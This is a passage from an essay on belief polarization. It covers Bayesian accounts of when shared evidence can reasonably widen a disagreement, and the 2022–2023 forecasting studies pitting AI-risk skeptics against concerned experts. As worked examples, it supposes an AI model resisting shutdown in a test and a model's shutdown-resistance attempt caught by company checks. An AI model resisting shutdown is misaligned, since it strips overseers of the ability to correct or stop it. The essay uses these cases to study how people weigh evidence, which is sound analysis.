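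Gerber and Green list three studies that measured opinions directly and found divergence, including one on capital punishment. In another, from 1975, 11 Christian believers and 8 non-believers accepted as true an invented report of archaeological evidence against the Resurrection. The believers became somewhat firmer in their faith and the non-believers more skeptical. In the third, on coffee and disease, drinkers and non-drinkers who read evidence of harm moved in the same direction by different amounts, while non-drinkers who read that coffee was harmless became more convinced that it was dangerous. These studies show that divergence can happen, but a sample of 19 people and one puzzling result are weak evidence that it usually does.

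### Breakdowns that stopped short of disaster

The death penalty experiments used two studies with opposing findings, but a single accident can also support both sides. In *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns*, Plous (1991) gave supporters and opponents of a technology identical accounts of breakdowns. Supporters focused on the safeguards having worked, and opponents focused on the breakdowns having happened at all.

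Both facts are true and relevant, so each side went wrong only if it ignored one of them. Suppose a dangerous technology is four times as likely as a safe one to have a breakdown, and its safeguards are half as likely to contain it. Together, the breakdown and its containment have a likelihood ratio of 4 × 0.5, or 2, in favour of danger, so someone who began at even odds should rise to a 67% probability of danger. Someone who counts only the breakdown will rise to 80%, while someone who counts only the working safeguards will fall to 33%. With other numbers the full calculation could favour the supporters, but the two partial readings would still move people in opposite directions.

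This is the closest older parallel to incidents involving AI. When a company announces that its monitoring caught a model breaking the rules, it reports both a failure and a safeguard that worked, and each camp can focus on the part it expected.

Trust may matter more than knowledge. Levi and Holder (1988), in *Psychological Factors in the Nuclear Power Controversy*, surveyed 289 undergraduates at a school near a nuclear power plant. Supporters and opponents knew equally many facts about nuclear power, but supporters had more trust in information from government and industry, and in officials' willingness to protect the public. Such trust works as an auxiliary belief. If safeguards contain an accident, someone who trusts the operators will expect them to work again, while someone who distrusts the operators may attribute that to luck. More facts about the accident wouldn't remove this difference.

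A much worse accident may not change many minds either. *Reconciling nuclear risk* (Jones, Elgueta and Eiser, 2015) reports that in British polls, public approval of nuclear power shifted only slightly and temporarily after the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011. The polls show no sign of polarization, but they suggest that opinions about a technology can stay largely the same after a disaster that both sides acknowledge.

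### Experts whose forecasts failed

In most of these experiments, students or members of the public read about subjects they had not studied. The psychologist Philip Tetlock instead worked with people who studied politics for a living. From the 1980s onwards he collected their forecasts on questions such as whether the Soviet Communist Party would keep power, and later asked them about the results. He reported the findings in a 1999 article and in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which covers the forecasts of 284 experts.

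Experts whose forecasts had failed seldom gave up the theory behind them. Some said that the conditions for their forecast had never been met, or that an unforeseeable outside shock had upset it. Others said that the event was still on its way and only the timing was off, or that it had almost happened. Someone who had expected the Soviet Union to survive, for example, could point to the hardliners' coup of August 1991, which might have succeeded with more competent plotters. Experts could also say that politics is too unpredictable for one failure to prove much, or that they had made the right mistake, because overestimating a danger was better than underestimating it.

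Any of these defences may be correct in a particular case. The coup did happen, and a forecast can be a few years early without being foolish. Tetlock was suspicious because experts used the defences selectively. Those whose forecasts had failed were much more likely to say that history had nearly gone the other way than those whose forecasts had come true, although a close call should count equally for both. He also asked experts in advance how much an outcome should change their minds. When the outcome went against them, they changed their minds less than their earlier answers required.

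In the 1999 article, Tetlock also ran a version of the death penalty experiment on experts. He asked them to imagine that researchers had found documents in historical archives, and varied what the documents showed. The experts found more fault with the research when its conclusions contradicted their view of history.

Both sides of the AI dispute can defend predictions that haven't come true in the same ways. Someone who predicted a stall in progress or an early disaster can say that it is merely late. If an AI incident does little damage, a concerned forecaster can say that it almost became a catastrophe. One useful test of such a claim is whether the person would have accepted the same kind of excuse from an opponent.

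Tetlock's experts changed their views too little, but being wrong mostly did not make them more confident, so his results are not evidence of polarization. Their failure also differs from the biased rating of studies, since an expert can accept that an event happened as reported and still deny that it matters to the theory.

### Moving in the same direction

Guess and Coppock's larger project consisted of three survey experiments, on gun control (about 2,100 participants), the minimum wage (nearly 1,200) and capital punishment (just under 700). They randomly assigned participants to information for or against a position, or to a comparison condition, and looked for backlash, meaning a shift in views against the evidence.

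In the minimum wage experiment, people watched videos and then typed in what they thought the federal minimum should be. After adjusting for people's characteristics and earlier answers, the researchers estimated that the full amount of information in favour of an increase raised the preferred wage in every group, by $1.51 among Democrats, $1.22 among independents and $0.80 among Republicans. Information against an increase lowered it by $1.38, $1.04 and $1.05 respectively.

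The capital punishment experiment measured belief in deterrence on a seven-point scale. Each study that found no deterrence lowered the belief by 0.50 points among conservatives and 0.18 among liberals. Each study that found deterrence raised it by 0.11 points among conservatives, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and by 0.30 among liberals. Conservatives therefore responded more to the evidence they would usually find unwelcome. Their support for the death penalty fell only about half as much as their belief in deterrence.

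The effects on gun control views were mostly small. One subgroup, people who considered the issue unimportant, seemed to show backlash, but that effect vanished once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Coppock extended the argument in his book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), which draws on many survey experiments. He found that people on opposite sides usually move in the direction of the evidence, and by similar amounts.

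An earlier experiment fits this less well. *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and Its Antithesis* (2010) measured the views of 187 undergraduates before and after they read information on only one side of the death penalty debate. Those who began as opponents became less opposed, while supporters did not change significantly, so the two groups did not move apart.

Opposed groups also move in parallel outside the laboratory. Gerber and Green compared yearly changes in presidential approval among Democrats and Republicans between 1953 and 1988. The changes had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect proportion. If each party's supporters had ignored bad news about their own president, approval in the two parties would have moved separately. Democrats and Republicans still disagreed about every president, because the gap between two groups doesn't close when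 both move by the same amount.

The strongest test of whether some groups resist evidence more than others is *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025), a study that researchers with opposing views carried out together. The team, which included Tetlock, had members who had published evidence for each of three views: that conservatives are more rigid, that both sides are equally rigid, and that people at the extremes are the most rigid. They listed 44 ways earlier researchers had measured rigidity and found only one they all accepted, how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. They registered their main analyses in advance, and a moderator who had not published in support of any of the three views analysed the data.

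The two studies had 6,181 American participants in all. On a scale from 0 to 100, each person rated the accuracy of several political statements, such as a claim that the economy does better under Democratic presidents. They then read a summary of research supporting each statement and rated it again. Across the topics in the first study, between 58% and 68% of people moved towards the evidence, 11% to 24% did not move, and 18% to 25% moved away from it. In the second, between 54% and 67% moved towards it and 11% to 17% moved away.

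Counting everyone who moved away as a case of backlash probably overestimates it. People who rate the same statement twice on a scale of 0 to 100 often give slightly different numbers, and there was no control group that saw no evidence to show how common this is. Without one, it is also unclear how many people raised their ratings because of the evidence, since some may have done so to please the researchers.

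Differences between the political groups were small. In the first study, conservatives moved by 17.7 points on average and liberals by 20.4. Across both studies combined, a person one standard deviation (a measure of spread) more politically extreme than average moved 1.0 to 1.5 points less. Researchers chose the skeptical and concerned forecasters of 2023 because their views were far apart, but this kind of political extremity would explain very little of their failure to converge.

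The team agreed on the size and direction of the effects and doubted that they had much practical importance, but expected other scholars to disagree about how to interpret them. Scholars who think conservatives are more rigid could point out that the difference, though very small, in both studies was in the direction they expected, while those who think both sides are equally rigid could point out that it was close to zero. The team had deliberately not agreed beforehand on how large an effect would have to be to matter. It had followed Jervis's advice to be explicit about its methods, but had not decided what would count against each theory, so both interpretations remained possible.

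These findings make it unlikely that evidence about AI routinely drives the two camps apart. But most of them come from people who had little at stake and read for only a few minutes, and the evidence was clearly presented as a study's finding that something was true or false. An AI incident is more like one of Plous's breakdowns, where readers have to decide which part matters and their prior views can influence the answer more. Even so, the medians in the 2023 study moved slightly towards each other over eight weeks. The skeptics and the concerned forecasters did not reach agreement, but two groups can disagree for years while both respond to the evidence in the same direction.

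## When shared evidence can reasonably widen a disagreement

Most people in those experiments moved with the evidence, but a few groups moved apart, and psychologists long treated such cases as proof of bad reasoning. Ross, one of the three researchers behind the 1979 death penalty study, wrote with Anderson in 1982 that polarization was "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable", meaning any strategy that people ought to follow. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) quote and dispute this claim in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*. They and several other researchers have worked out how someone who follows Bayes' rule without error could change their beliefs, and only patterns that such a person could never show are proof of bias.

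### When both sides agree on what the evidence means

If two people assign the same likelihood ratio to a finding, they have to update in the same direction. Jern and colleagues illustrate this with two doctors who disagree about which of two diseases a patient has. If the doctors agree on how often each disease produces high cholesterol, a high reading can't make both surer of their own diagnoses, or both less sure. Many psychologists nevertheless thought that the same evidence could reasonably bring opposing views closer together but never push them further apart.

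The gap in percentage points can grow even when both sides agree on how strong the evidence is. Suppose the median skeptic and the median concerned participant of 2023 both accept a series of findings with a combined likelihood ratio of 55 in favour of catastrophe. The concerned participant goes from 25% to about 95% and the skeptic from 0.1% to about 5%, so the gap grows from 25 points to 90. Evidence stronger than this would narrow the gap, and at a combined ratio of 3,000 they would be at 99.9% and 75%. Their odds differ by the same factor of 333 throughout.

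Gerber and Green work out a similar case for beliefs about a quantity, such as how corrupt a politician is. Each voter has an estimate and some uncertainty about it, expressed as a variance. The new information has a variance too, which is small for a thorough investigation and large for a rumour. Bayes' rule then gives:

new estimate = old estimate + (evidence − old estimate) × old variance ÷ (old variance + evidence variance)

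Everyone therefore moves part of the way towards the evidence. If two voters rate the corruption at 2 and 8 on a ten-point scale, and evidence as uncertain as their own views points to 6, they move to 4 and 7. They move in opposite directions because the evidence lies between their views, but end up closer together.

Under this model, people can also reasonably doubt evidence, but they should not ignore it. Gerber and Green imagine a supervisor who has heard from a dozen people that an employee is doing badly, and then hears from one more who thinks he is very capable. The supervisor can reasonably suspect that the last colleague is wrong, but should still become slightly less sure that the employee is doing badly. By this standard, the students in the 1979 experiment could call the unwelcome study unconvincing, but it should still have shifted their views a little.

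Gerber and Green allow two cases in which shared evidence can reasonably widen a disagreement. First, people may want different things. Evidence that the death penalty deters crime but also leads to wrongful executions may push one voter towards supporting it and another towards opposing it. Second, people may trust different parts of the same evidence. Gerber and Green doubted that this could explain polarization in the laboratory, because differences in trust should cancel out across a group.

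### A test that may have been contrived

Trust is one kind of auxiliary belief. Jern and colleagues give the example of Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is ahead. Neither makes a mistake in reasoning, but Alice thinks Smith has the white pieces and concludes that he is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith has black and concludes that Jones is.

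A safety test can widen a disagreement in the same way. Suppose two readers see a report that an AI model resisted being shut down in a test. They disagree about whether AI is hard to control and about whether the test was contrived, for example because the instructions practically pushed the model into resisting. In a contrived test, the probability that the model resists is 0.7 whether or not AI is hard to control. In a realistic test, it is 0.8 if AI is hard to control and 0.1 if not.

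A worried reader thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the test was contrived, and a doubtful reader thinks it is 0.9. Their priors are 25% and 0.1%, the 2023 medians, although that study asked about catastrophe and not about control. Each reader averages over the two kinds of test:

| | Worried reader | Doubtful reader |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of resistance if AI is hard to control | 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.78 | 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.71 |
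| Probability of resistance if it is not | 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22 | 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Before the report | 25% | 0.1% |
| After the report | 54% | 0.11% |

The report made both readers more worried but left them further apart on every scale. Their odds differed by a factor of 333 before the report and by more than 1,000 after it. Changing a reader's opinion of the test affects the worried reader's percentage much more than the doubtful reader's. The worried reader would finish at 27% instead of 54% if they shared the doubtful reader's opinion of the test, while the doubtful reader would finish at only 0.35% with the worried reader's opinion.

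The report should also raise both readers' probability that the test was contrived, because resistance is common in contrived tests and uncommon in realistic ones unless AI is hard to control. The worried reader's probability rises from 20% to 39%, and the doubtful reader's from 90% to 98%. The table already accounts for this. If the doubtful reader recalculated the likelihood ratio for the same report using 98%, they would count the report twice, and the ratio would shrink from 1.1 to almost exactly 1.

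### A failure that the checks caught

The report could never move these two readers in opposite directions, because it is neutral if the test was contrived and alarming if the test was realistic. Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *Apparent Bias*, prove that shared evidence can move two people in opposite directions only if it is "equivocal" or "unbalanced". Equivocal evidence supports the claim under one answer to the auxiliary question and counts against it under the other. Unbalanced evidence is more probable under one answer than the other, whether or not the claim is true.

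A caught failure can be read as evidence of either safety or danger. Jern and colleagues suggest that in Plous's experiment on nuclear power, supporters had a "fault-tolerant" view, in which breakdowns are inevitable and a safe plant contains them. Opponents may have had a "fault-free" view, in which any breakdown is a sign that the plant is unsafe.

Suppose a company announces that a model tried to resist shutdown and that the company's checks stopped it. If such attempts are rare in controllable AI, the probability of this announcement might be 0.6 if AI is hard to control and 0.2 if it is not. If all AI routinely makes such attempts, and control consists in catching them, the probabilities might instead be 0.3 if AI is hard to control and 0.6 if it is not. Suppose also that the worried reader gives the "routine" view a probability of 0.2 and the doubtful reader gives it 0.9. Their likelihood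 ratios are then 1.9 and 0.59, so the worried reader's probability that AI is hard to control rises from 25% to 39%, while the doubtful reader's falls from 0.1% to 0.06%. With these numbers, the announcement should make anyone who gives the "routine" view more than about 57% think it less likely that AI is hard to control.

Unbalanced evidence can also widen a disagreement, but less directly. In an example from Benoît and Dubra, a study finds that murders rose in two places after they adopted the death penalty, which is evidence against deterrence. But the study also suggests that places adopt the penalty when murder is already rising. Someone who has come to associate that pattern with deterrence can end up more confident that the penalty deters. In the example, this person's confidence rises from 50.1% to 50.2% while another person's falls from 47.9% to 47.7%, so the effect is possible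 but tiny.

### Why whole camps might split the same way

Shared evidence can more easily justify a widening gap between two people than between two groups. A worried reader who thought attempts were routine would lower their estimate from 25% to 16% after the announcement, moving towards the skeptics. If opinions about attempts were unrelated to opinions about control, such cases would be as common as the opposite ones, and the camps would not separate. The usual explanation for a split between camps is that people choose whichever auxiliary belief protects their view.

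Benoît and Dubra suggest instead that earlier evidence had already sorted people. In another experiment by Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear deterrence read about a false alarm that put American forces on heightened readiness for three minutes. Most of them already knew of the incident. Those who still thought deterrence was safe probably gave the most weight to safeguards, so another account of safeguards working reassured them further.

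The example of the caught attempt shows how this sorting happens. Two people both start at 50% on AI being hard to control and differ only on whether attempts are routine, which one puts at 20% and the other at 90%. One announcement moves them to 66% and 37% respectively, and a second moves them to 75% and 26%. An observer who met them between the two announcements would see a worried person and a doubtful one respond in opposite ways to the same news, and might conclude that each had distorted it.

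Benoît and Dubra prove that experts who know the same body of evidence will split completely, with belief rising in everyone above some level and falling in everyone below it, if and only if the new evidence is equivocal and similar to the old. Business cycle economists, for example, agree that wages move little in a recession while employment moves a lot. Some take this as a sign that markets work badly and others as a sign that they work well, so another recession of the same kind will tend to strengthen both opinions. People who have followed AI incidents for years may be in the same position, in which case their expertise would make them more likely to split.

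The mechanism does not work with unfamiliar evidence. If people form their views of deterrence from near misses, and then read experiments on how people judge risk and brain research on how they react to threats, some will become more favourable to deterrence and others less, but there is little reason for the split to follow their earlier positions.

Benoît and Dubra assume that everyone had the same prior before acquiring private information. Under this assumption, beliefs eventually converge, although the population may keep polarizing along the way. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* argues that even an infinite stream of shared evidence does not guarantee that ideally rational people avoid polarization. The caught attempts show one way this could happen. In the numbers above, the announcement has a probability of 0.6 if attempts are rare and AI is hard to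 control, and also 0.6 if attempts are routine and AI is controllable. Suppose that 60% of a very long series of tests ended in a caught attempt. The two people who began at 50% would then settle at 80% and 10%, and further tests of the same kind could not bring them together. They would need different evidence, such as a reliable count of the attempts that the checks missed.

### Whether people reason like this

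Jern and colleagues don't claim that participants in the older studies reasoned in a way that would justify their polarization, only that the data cannot rule it out. To see how special the assumptions behind justified polarization are, they simulated reasoners with randomly chosen probabilities, using three structures in which a third factor affects the evidence. Two reasoners' beliefs moved apart in 4.8% to 11.7% of trials, depending on the structure and how the probabilities were chosen. Divergence is therefore not extremely rare in these simulations, but because the probabilities were random, the rates are a poor guide to how often it happens in real disputes.

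They also ran an experiment with 417 people recruited online. Participants saw how common each of four diseases was, with two diseases in each of two classes, and judged which class a patient's disease belonged to. They then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, the results named a common disease from the favoured class and a rare one from the other, so a careful reasoner would treat the second result as a probable error and become more certain. In another, the result from the favoured class was the less likely of the two, so a careful reasoner would become less certain.

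When the researchers pointed out that the two tests couldn't both be right, 43% of people became more certain in the first condition, compared with 22% in a control group, and 63% became less certain in the second, compared with 39%. Without the reminder, people shifted in the same directions, but the most common response was to become less certain, even when people should have become more certain. People's priors therefore affected their responses in roughly the right way, though many people responded incorrectly. The task was abstract and unemotional, unlike an argument about human extinction.

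### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

Edwards and Smith found in experiments that people search unwelcome arguments for flaws more thoroughly than welcome ones. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly defends part of this habit. He contrasts it with a kind of dogmatism that Saul Kripke described, in which someone reasons that because their belief is true, any evidence against it must be misleading and may be ignored.

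Kelly imagines Socrates offering Cebes, who doesn't believe the soul is immortal, an argument that it is. Cebes would be a dogmatist if he rejected the argument simply because he thinks its conclusion is false. But if his disbelief makes him examine the argument more closely and he finds a real equivocation, he is entitled to reject it, because the flaw is just as real as if a believer had found it. Scientists likewise spend more effort on results their theory can't explain than on those it can, and Kelly doesn't think this is unreasonable.

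Scrutiny also turns up alternative explanations. If a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour, a believer in deterrence accepts that the death penalty explains the difference, while a disbeliever looks for another explanation and may find a good one. Kelly argues that how strongly data support a hypothesis depends on the rival explanations a person knows about. The two people may therefore reasonably end up with different levels of confidence from the same data, because one knows of an explanation that the other doesn't.

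Kelly himself adds a large reservation to this defence. People who don't know that they check unwelcome evidence harder may be reasonable in trusting what they have found, but those who do know should be less confident in beliefs that have probably benefited from the habit. That applies to anyone in the AI dispute who has read this research. A skeptic may know the weaknesses of the alarming tests well, and a concerned researcher those of the reassuring ones, so each could learn from the other.

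Other writers think Kelly concedes too little. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) argues that closer scrutiny is reasonable only if there is a real possibility that the evidence will lower the person's confidence. Otherwise the scrutiny is just for show and no better than dogmatism. *Affective polarization, evidence, and evidentialism* considers the theory that a belief is justified whenever it fits the evidence a person has at the time. That theory counts beliefs based on one-sided searching as justified, which the chapter treats as a reason to doubt that the theory is complete. In a later talk, *Belief Polarization, Group Polarization, and Bias*, Kelly noted that his argument had relied on the best psychological account then available, and he reopened the question.

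### Conditions on the defence

An auxiliary belief can justify a divergence only if the person has independent reasons for it. The doubtful reader may assign a probability of 0.9 to the test being contrived because they have read its instructions, or because similar tests have turned out to be artificial. If their only reason is their belief that AI is easy to control, they are counting their prior twice, as the intelligence analysts did with Iraq's front companies.

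Readers also have to revise their auxiliary belief about whether the shutdown test is realistic when they get evidence about it. If an outside inspection established that the test was realistic, its likelihood ratio would be 8 for everyone, and the worried reader should move to 73% and the doubtful reader to 0.8%. If the inspection established that the test was contrived, both should return to their priors. A reader who accepts the inspection but doesn't change their forecast was not relying on the auxiliary belief.

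The same standard applies to the opposite result. Suppose the model had let the testers shut it down. The worried reader, still at 0.2 on "contrived", should lower their estimate from 25% to about 9%. They cannot then decide that the test was probably artificial, or that the model was pretending, unless their original figures allowed for that. Before the test, they gave resistance a probability of 36%, so they had a 36% chance of rising to 54% and a 64% chance of falling to 9%. Weighted by those chances, the two estimates average out to 25%, as they must for a consistent forecaster.

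Kevin Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, thinks most rational defences of polarization fall short on this last requirement. They explain why two people might respond differently to a given piece of evidence, but not why beliefs often change in directions people could have predicted, which standard Bayesian reasoning doesn't allow.

*Rational Polarization*, by Dorst, drops some of the standard assumptions about rationality but still calls the resulting beliefs rational. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a critical forum post, describes his example. Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters can be completed into a word, which was determined by a fair coin flip. If she finds a word, she knows the answer, but if she finds nothing, she may have missed it. A standard Bayesian who finds half of the possible words would move to 100% confidence on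 success and 33% on failure, for an expected confidence of 50%. Dorst argues that Haley's reasonable confidence should average more than 50%, because her evidence is easier to judge when there is a word to find. Searching for a flaw in a study that challenges one's views is a similar task. If he is right, a predictable drift in someone's views is a warning sign of bias but not proof of it.

### Telling reasonable divergence from bias

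Benoît and Dubra show that when everyone's earlier evidence resembles the new, equivocal evidence, the people with the strongest opinions are the most likely to move apart. Many psychologists had taken this pattern as a sign of bias, but it may be only weak evidence of it.

An observer learns more by asking questions before the result comes in: how likely each person thinks it is that the test was contrived, why they think so, and what the opposite result would do to their forecast. Other signs are visible afterwards:

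- Someone becomes more confident whatever happens. Jern and colleagues compare this to a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favours red after a red, a black or a green. No set of auxiliary beliefs can justify it.
- Someone drops unwelcome evidence altogether. A careful reasoner who thinks a result is probably spurious still allows a small chance that it is right, and keeps that chance in the calculation.
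- A group splits along its old lines over evidence of an unfamiliar kind. Earlier evidence could not have sorted people on that auxiliary question, so the explanation offered by Benoît and Dubra does not apply.
- The order of the evidence decides the conclusion. Kelly's dogmatist hears two equally reliable authorities disagree and ends up believing whichever one they happened to consult first.
- Two people who were equally unsure beforehand, and trusted the source equally, respond to it by different amounts. Gerber and Green use this to separate biased from unbiased learning, but it requires someone to have measured both things in advance.

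Few studies have measured the auxiliary beliefs that these checks depend on. *Rational Irrationality*, which models beliefs about climate change, suggests that fitting Bayesian models to experimental data can help identify what drives polarization. To do the same for AI risk, researchers would need to ask forecasters how realistic tests are and how reliable safeguards are, as well as how likely catastrophe is.

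An observer of a disagreement usually has a view too. Ballantyne discusses the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who thought non-rational forces partly explained his colleague Robert Nozick's political views, and who kept his own views partly because he considered Nozick biased. The belief that an opponent is biased is an auxiliary belief, since it determines how much weight their testimony gets, and it needs independent support like any other.

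## The tournament of 2022 and the collaboration of 2023

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, along with participants' reasons for them, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and experts took part.

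Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and one of the organisers, explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* why the institute wanted numerical estimates. He said that in public debate, such as congressional hearings and policy workshops, speakers assume that the risks are big enough to matter but rarely state the probability they are starting from. He wanted to put the estimates of experts and of accurate forecasters on record, and he added that both groups might be wrong.

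### How the tournament worked

In an ordinary forecasting tournament, people answer questions that will soon be resolved, and the organisers reward the most accurate forecasters. A few months before the 2022 tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that this format suits existential risk badly, because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly and it is hard to find near-term events that are good stand-ins for the long-run outcome.

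The institute tried to get around this by rewarding participants both for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Rewarding persuasion alone would have favoured good debaters, including those who talk others into something false. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's work.

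These rewards work for a question that closes within a few years, but nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to pay anyone. The researchers therefore also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, because they could score those predictions immediately. This gives people a reason to think carefully about a distant question, but it rewards them for guessing their peers' views, which may be wrong. The people most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

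### What the two groups forecast

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The medians for AI by 2100, as Rosenberg and colleagues report them, were:

| Median forecast for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters | Experts' odds divided by superforecasters' odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6.3 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8.1 |

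Both groups thought that most AI catastrophes would not cause extinction. The experts' median probability of extinction was a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was a little under a fifth. These ratios are only a rough guide to what any one person believes, but they suggest that the groups disagreed mainly about whether a catastrophe would happen and less about whether anyone would survive it.

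The experts also gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for every other extinction risk in the tournament, including nuclear weapons and biological threats. The gap was much larger for AI, but a gap on every risk suggests that some of the disagreement isn't specific to AI. Experts may overrate the dangers they study, or superforecasters may underrate rare disasters because they have won forecasting contests by expecting little to change.

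The two groups often agreed about AI developments in the next few years but disagreed about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that neither group had been more accurate overall on the near-term questions that had closed. Four months of discussion did little to bring their views closer, even though they had worked in the same teams and had a reason to share their best arguments.

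### Objections to the tournament

Some readers thought the discussion had been too limited to show anything. Scott Alexander suggested in *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. He thought a couple of months of debate, alongside a dozen other questions, might not be enough for even a clever person to absorb them.

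Alexander also quoted Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters who were more concerned about AI. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He felt the organisers had spread the persuasion effort too thinly over 59 questions, and would have preferred to concentrate on the few that mattered most to the disagreement. Damien Laird, who also wrote about the tournament afterwards, said people posted fewer comments and chat messages as it went on.

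These reports come from individual participants. McCluskey wrote that he was aware of only a small fraction of the 169, and the institute says the experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories. Both accounts can be true, since a team could easily have had none of those researchers. Its members would then have heard a weaker case for AI risk than the one the objectors had in mind.

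McCluskey also admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten that some intelligent people regarded recent progress as hype. He was unprepared in 2022 to explain why he disagreed with them. Other readers of the results suspected that the experts in general talked mainly to people who shared their views and had spent too little time with thoughtful skeptics.

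Both complaints imply that longer and better discussion should bring the two groups' forecasts closer, whether the superforecasters had not understood the case for risk or the experts had not understood the case against it. The institute designed its next study partly to test this.

### Kahneman and adversarial collaboration

The new study used a method from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who introduced the term "adversarial collaboration". Scientists who disagree usually run their own experiments and then publish criticisms of each other's. Kahneman proposed that they design and run a study together.

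Kahneman published an example in 2001 with Ralph Hertwig and Barbara Mellers, in which the dispute concerned a well-known error. After reading a description of a woman, many people judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig believed the error would disappear if researchers asked about numbers of women instead of probabilities and removed an ambiguity in the word "and". Kahneman expected it to survive some of these changes. They agreed on the tests beforehand, with Mellers as arbiter, but the results didn't end their disagreement.

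Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, describe adversarial collaboration as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. Philip Tetlock, a coauthor of that paper who helped run both of the institute's studies, has used the method repeatedly. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, each side must show that it can describe the other's position fairly, and the two sides must then agree in advance on what evidence would shift each side's view.

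Adversarial collaborations don't usually produce a clear winner. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) draws on surveys and interviews of 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 of these projects. Most often, the projects led to a better understanding of the problem that combined parts of both views. Conflicts were generally minor. The projects needed more work at the start than ordinary ones, but the scholars thought that the results were of high quality and that the debate after publication was more thoughtful. The survey probably makes the method look smoother than it is, because all 29 scholars had completed a project and collaborations that collapsed halfway could not be included.

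The institute could meet only part of Kahneman's standard. In the study of political rigidity by Bowes and colleagues, the opponents chose a measure that all of them accepted, collected data and got an answer. No experiment in 2023 could show whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100, so the institute asked the participants to look for cruxes instead. It could therefore measure whether people changed their views after hearing each other out, but not whether their new views were more accurate.

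### Choosing the participants

The institute limited the group to eleven people on each side so that it could support every participant with moderators, calls and seminars. It chose the skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, from the 2022 tournament. They had to have forecast a low probability of extinction, given good reasons for their forecasts, and seemed collaborative to either the researchers or other participants.

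The researchers began their search for the concerned group with Open Philanthropy's recommendations, then looked more widely, including at the research organisations Rethink Priorities and Epoch. They wanted people who communicated well. They could only guess that these people would put the chance of catastrophe above 10%, and at least one put it at 4%.

Choosing people this way produced a much deeper disagreement than the tournament had found. In 2022, the odds that the median AI expert gave to extinction were about 8 times those of the median superforecaster. At the start of the 2023 study, the ratio between the two groups' medians was 333. The 2023 definition of existential catastrophe also included a collapse from which humanity never recovers, but that difference is far too small to explain a fortyfold increase. The 2023 study therefore shows what happens when people from opposite ends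 of the debate talk, not how far apart typical forecasters and typical AI experts are.

The institute also looked for people who were easy to work with, which should have made agreement more likely. If these 22 could not agree, a random selection of skeptical and concerned people would probably have done no better. But the institute chose people on both sides for their strong, well-reasoned views, and such people may be harder to persuade than those who have not yet thought much about the subject.

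The researchers disclosed that Open Philanthropy paid for the study, suggested participants and reading, and provided one of the speakers who answered the skeptics' questions. The study did little to alarm the skeptics, although Open Philanthropy has long treated AI as a serious danger and its involvement could have biased the study towards making them more worried.

### Eight weeks of reading and argument

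The core of the project ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. The researchers asked everyone to spend 3 to 10 hours a week on it, or 24 to 80 hours in total, and paid them by the hour. The median skeptic spent 80 hours, the most the institute would pay for, and some people carried on unpaid. The median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

Some of this difference came from the design. The institute asked the skeptics to prepare by reading *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, along with related material on AI and existential risk. It also held three one-hour question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk from the AI company DeepMind, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Open Philanthropy. Most of the skeptics attended these sessions.

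In the 2023 collaboration, the skeptics heard the case for AI risk from people who knew it well, which may not have happened in the 2022 tournament. The concerned group had no equivalent reading list or seminars on the case for doubt, and heard it mainly in discussion with the skeptics. The collaboration is therefore a fairly good test of the complaint that superforecasters had never heard the arguments, but a weaker test of the complaint that experts had never met a thoughtful skeptic.

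Most of the discussion took place in writing on a private online forum, where participants also entered their forecasts. Participants used their own names only within the project, and the published report uses aliases. Moderators started threads on the main points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when exchanges became combative.

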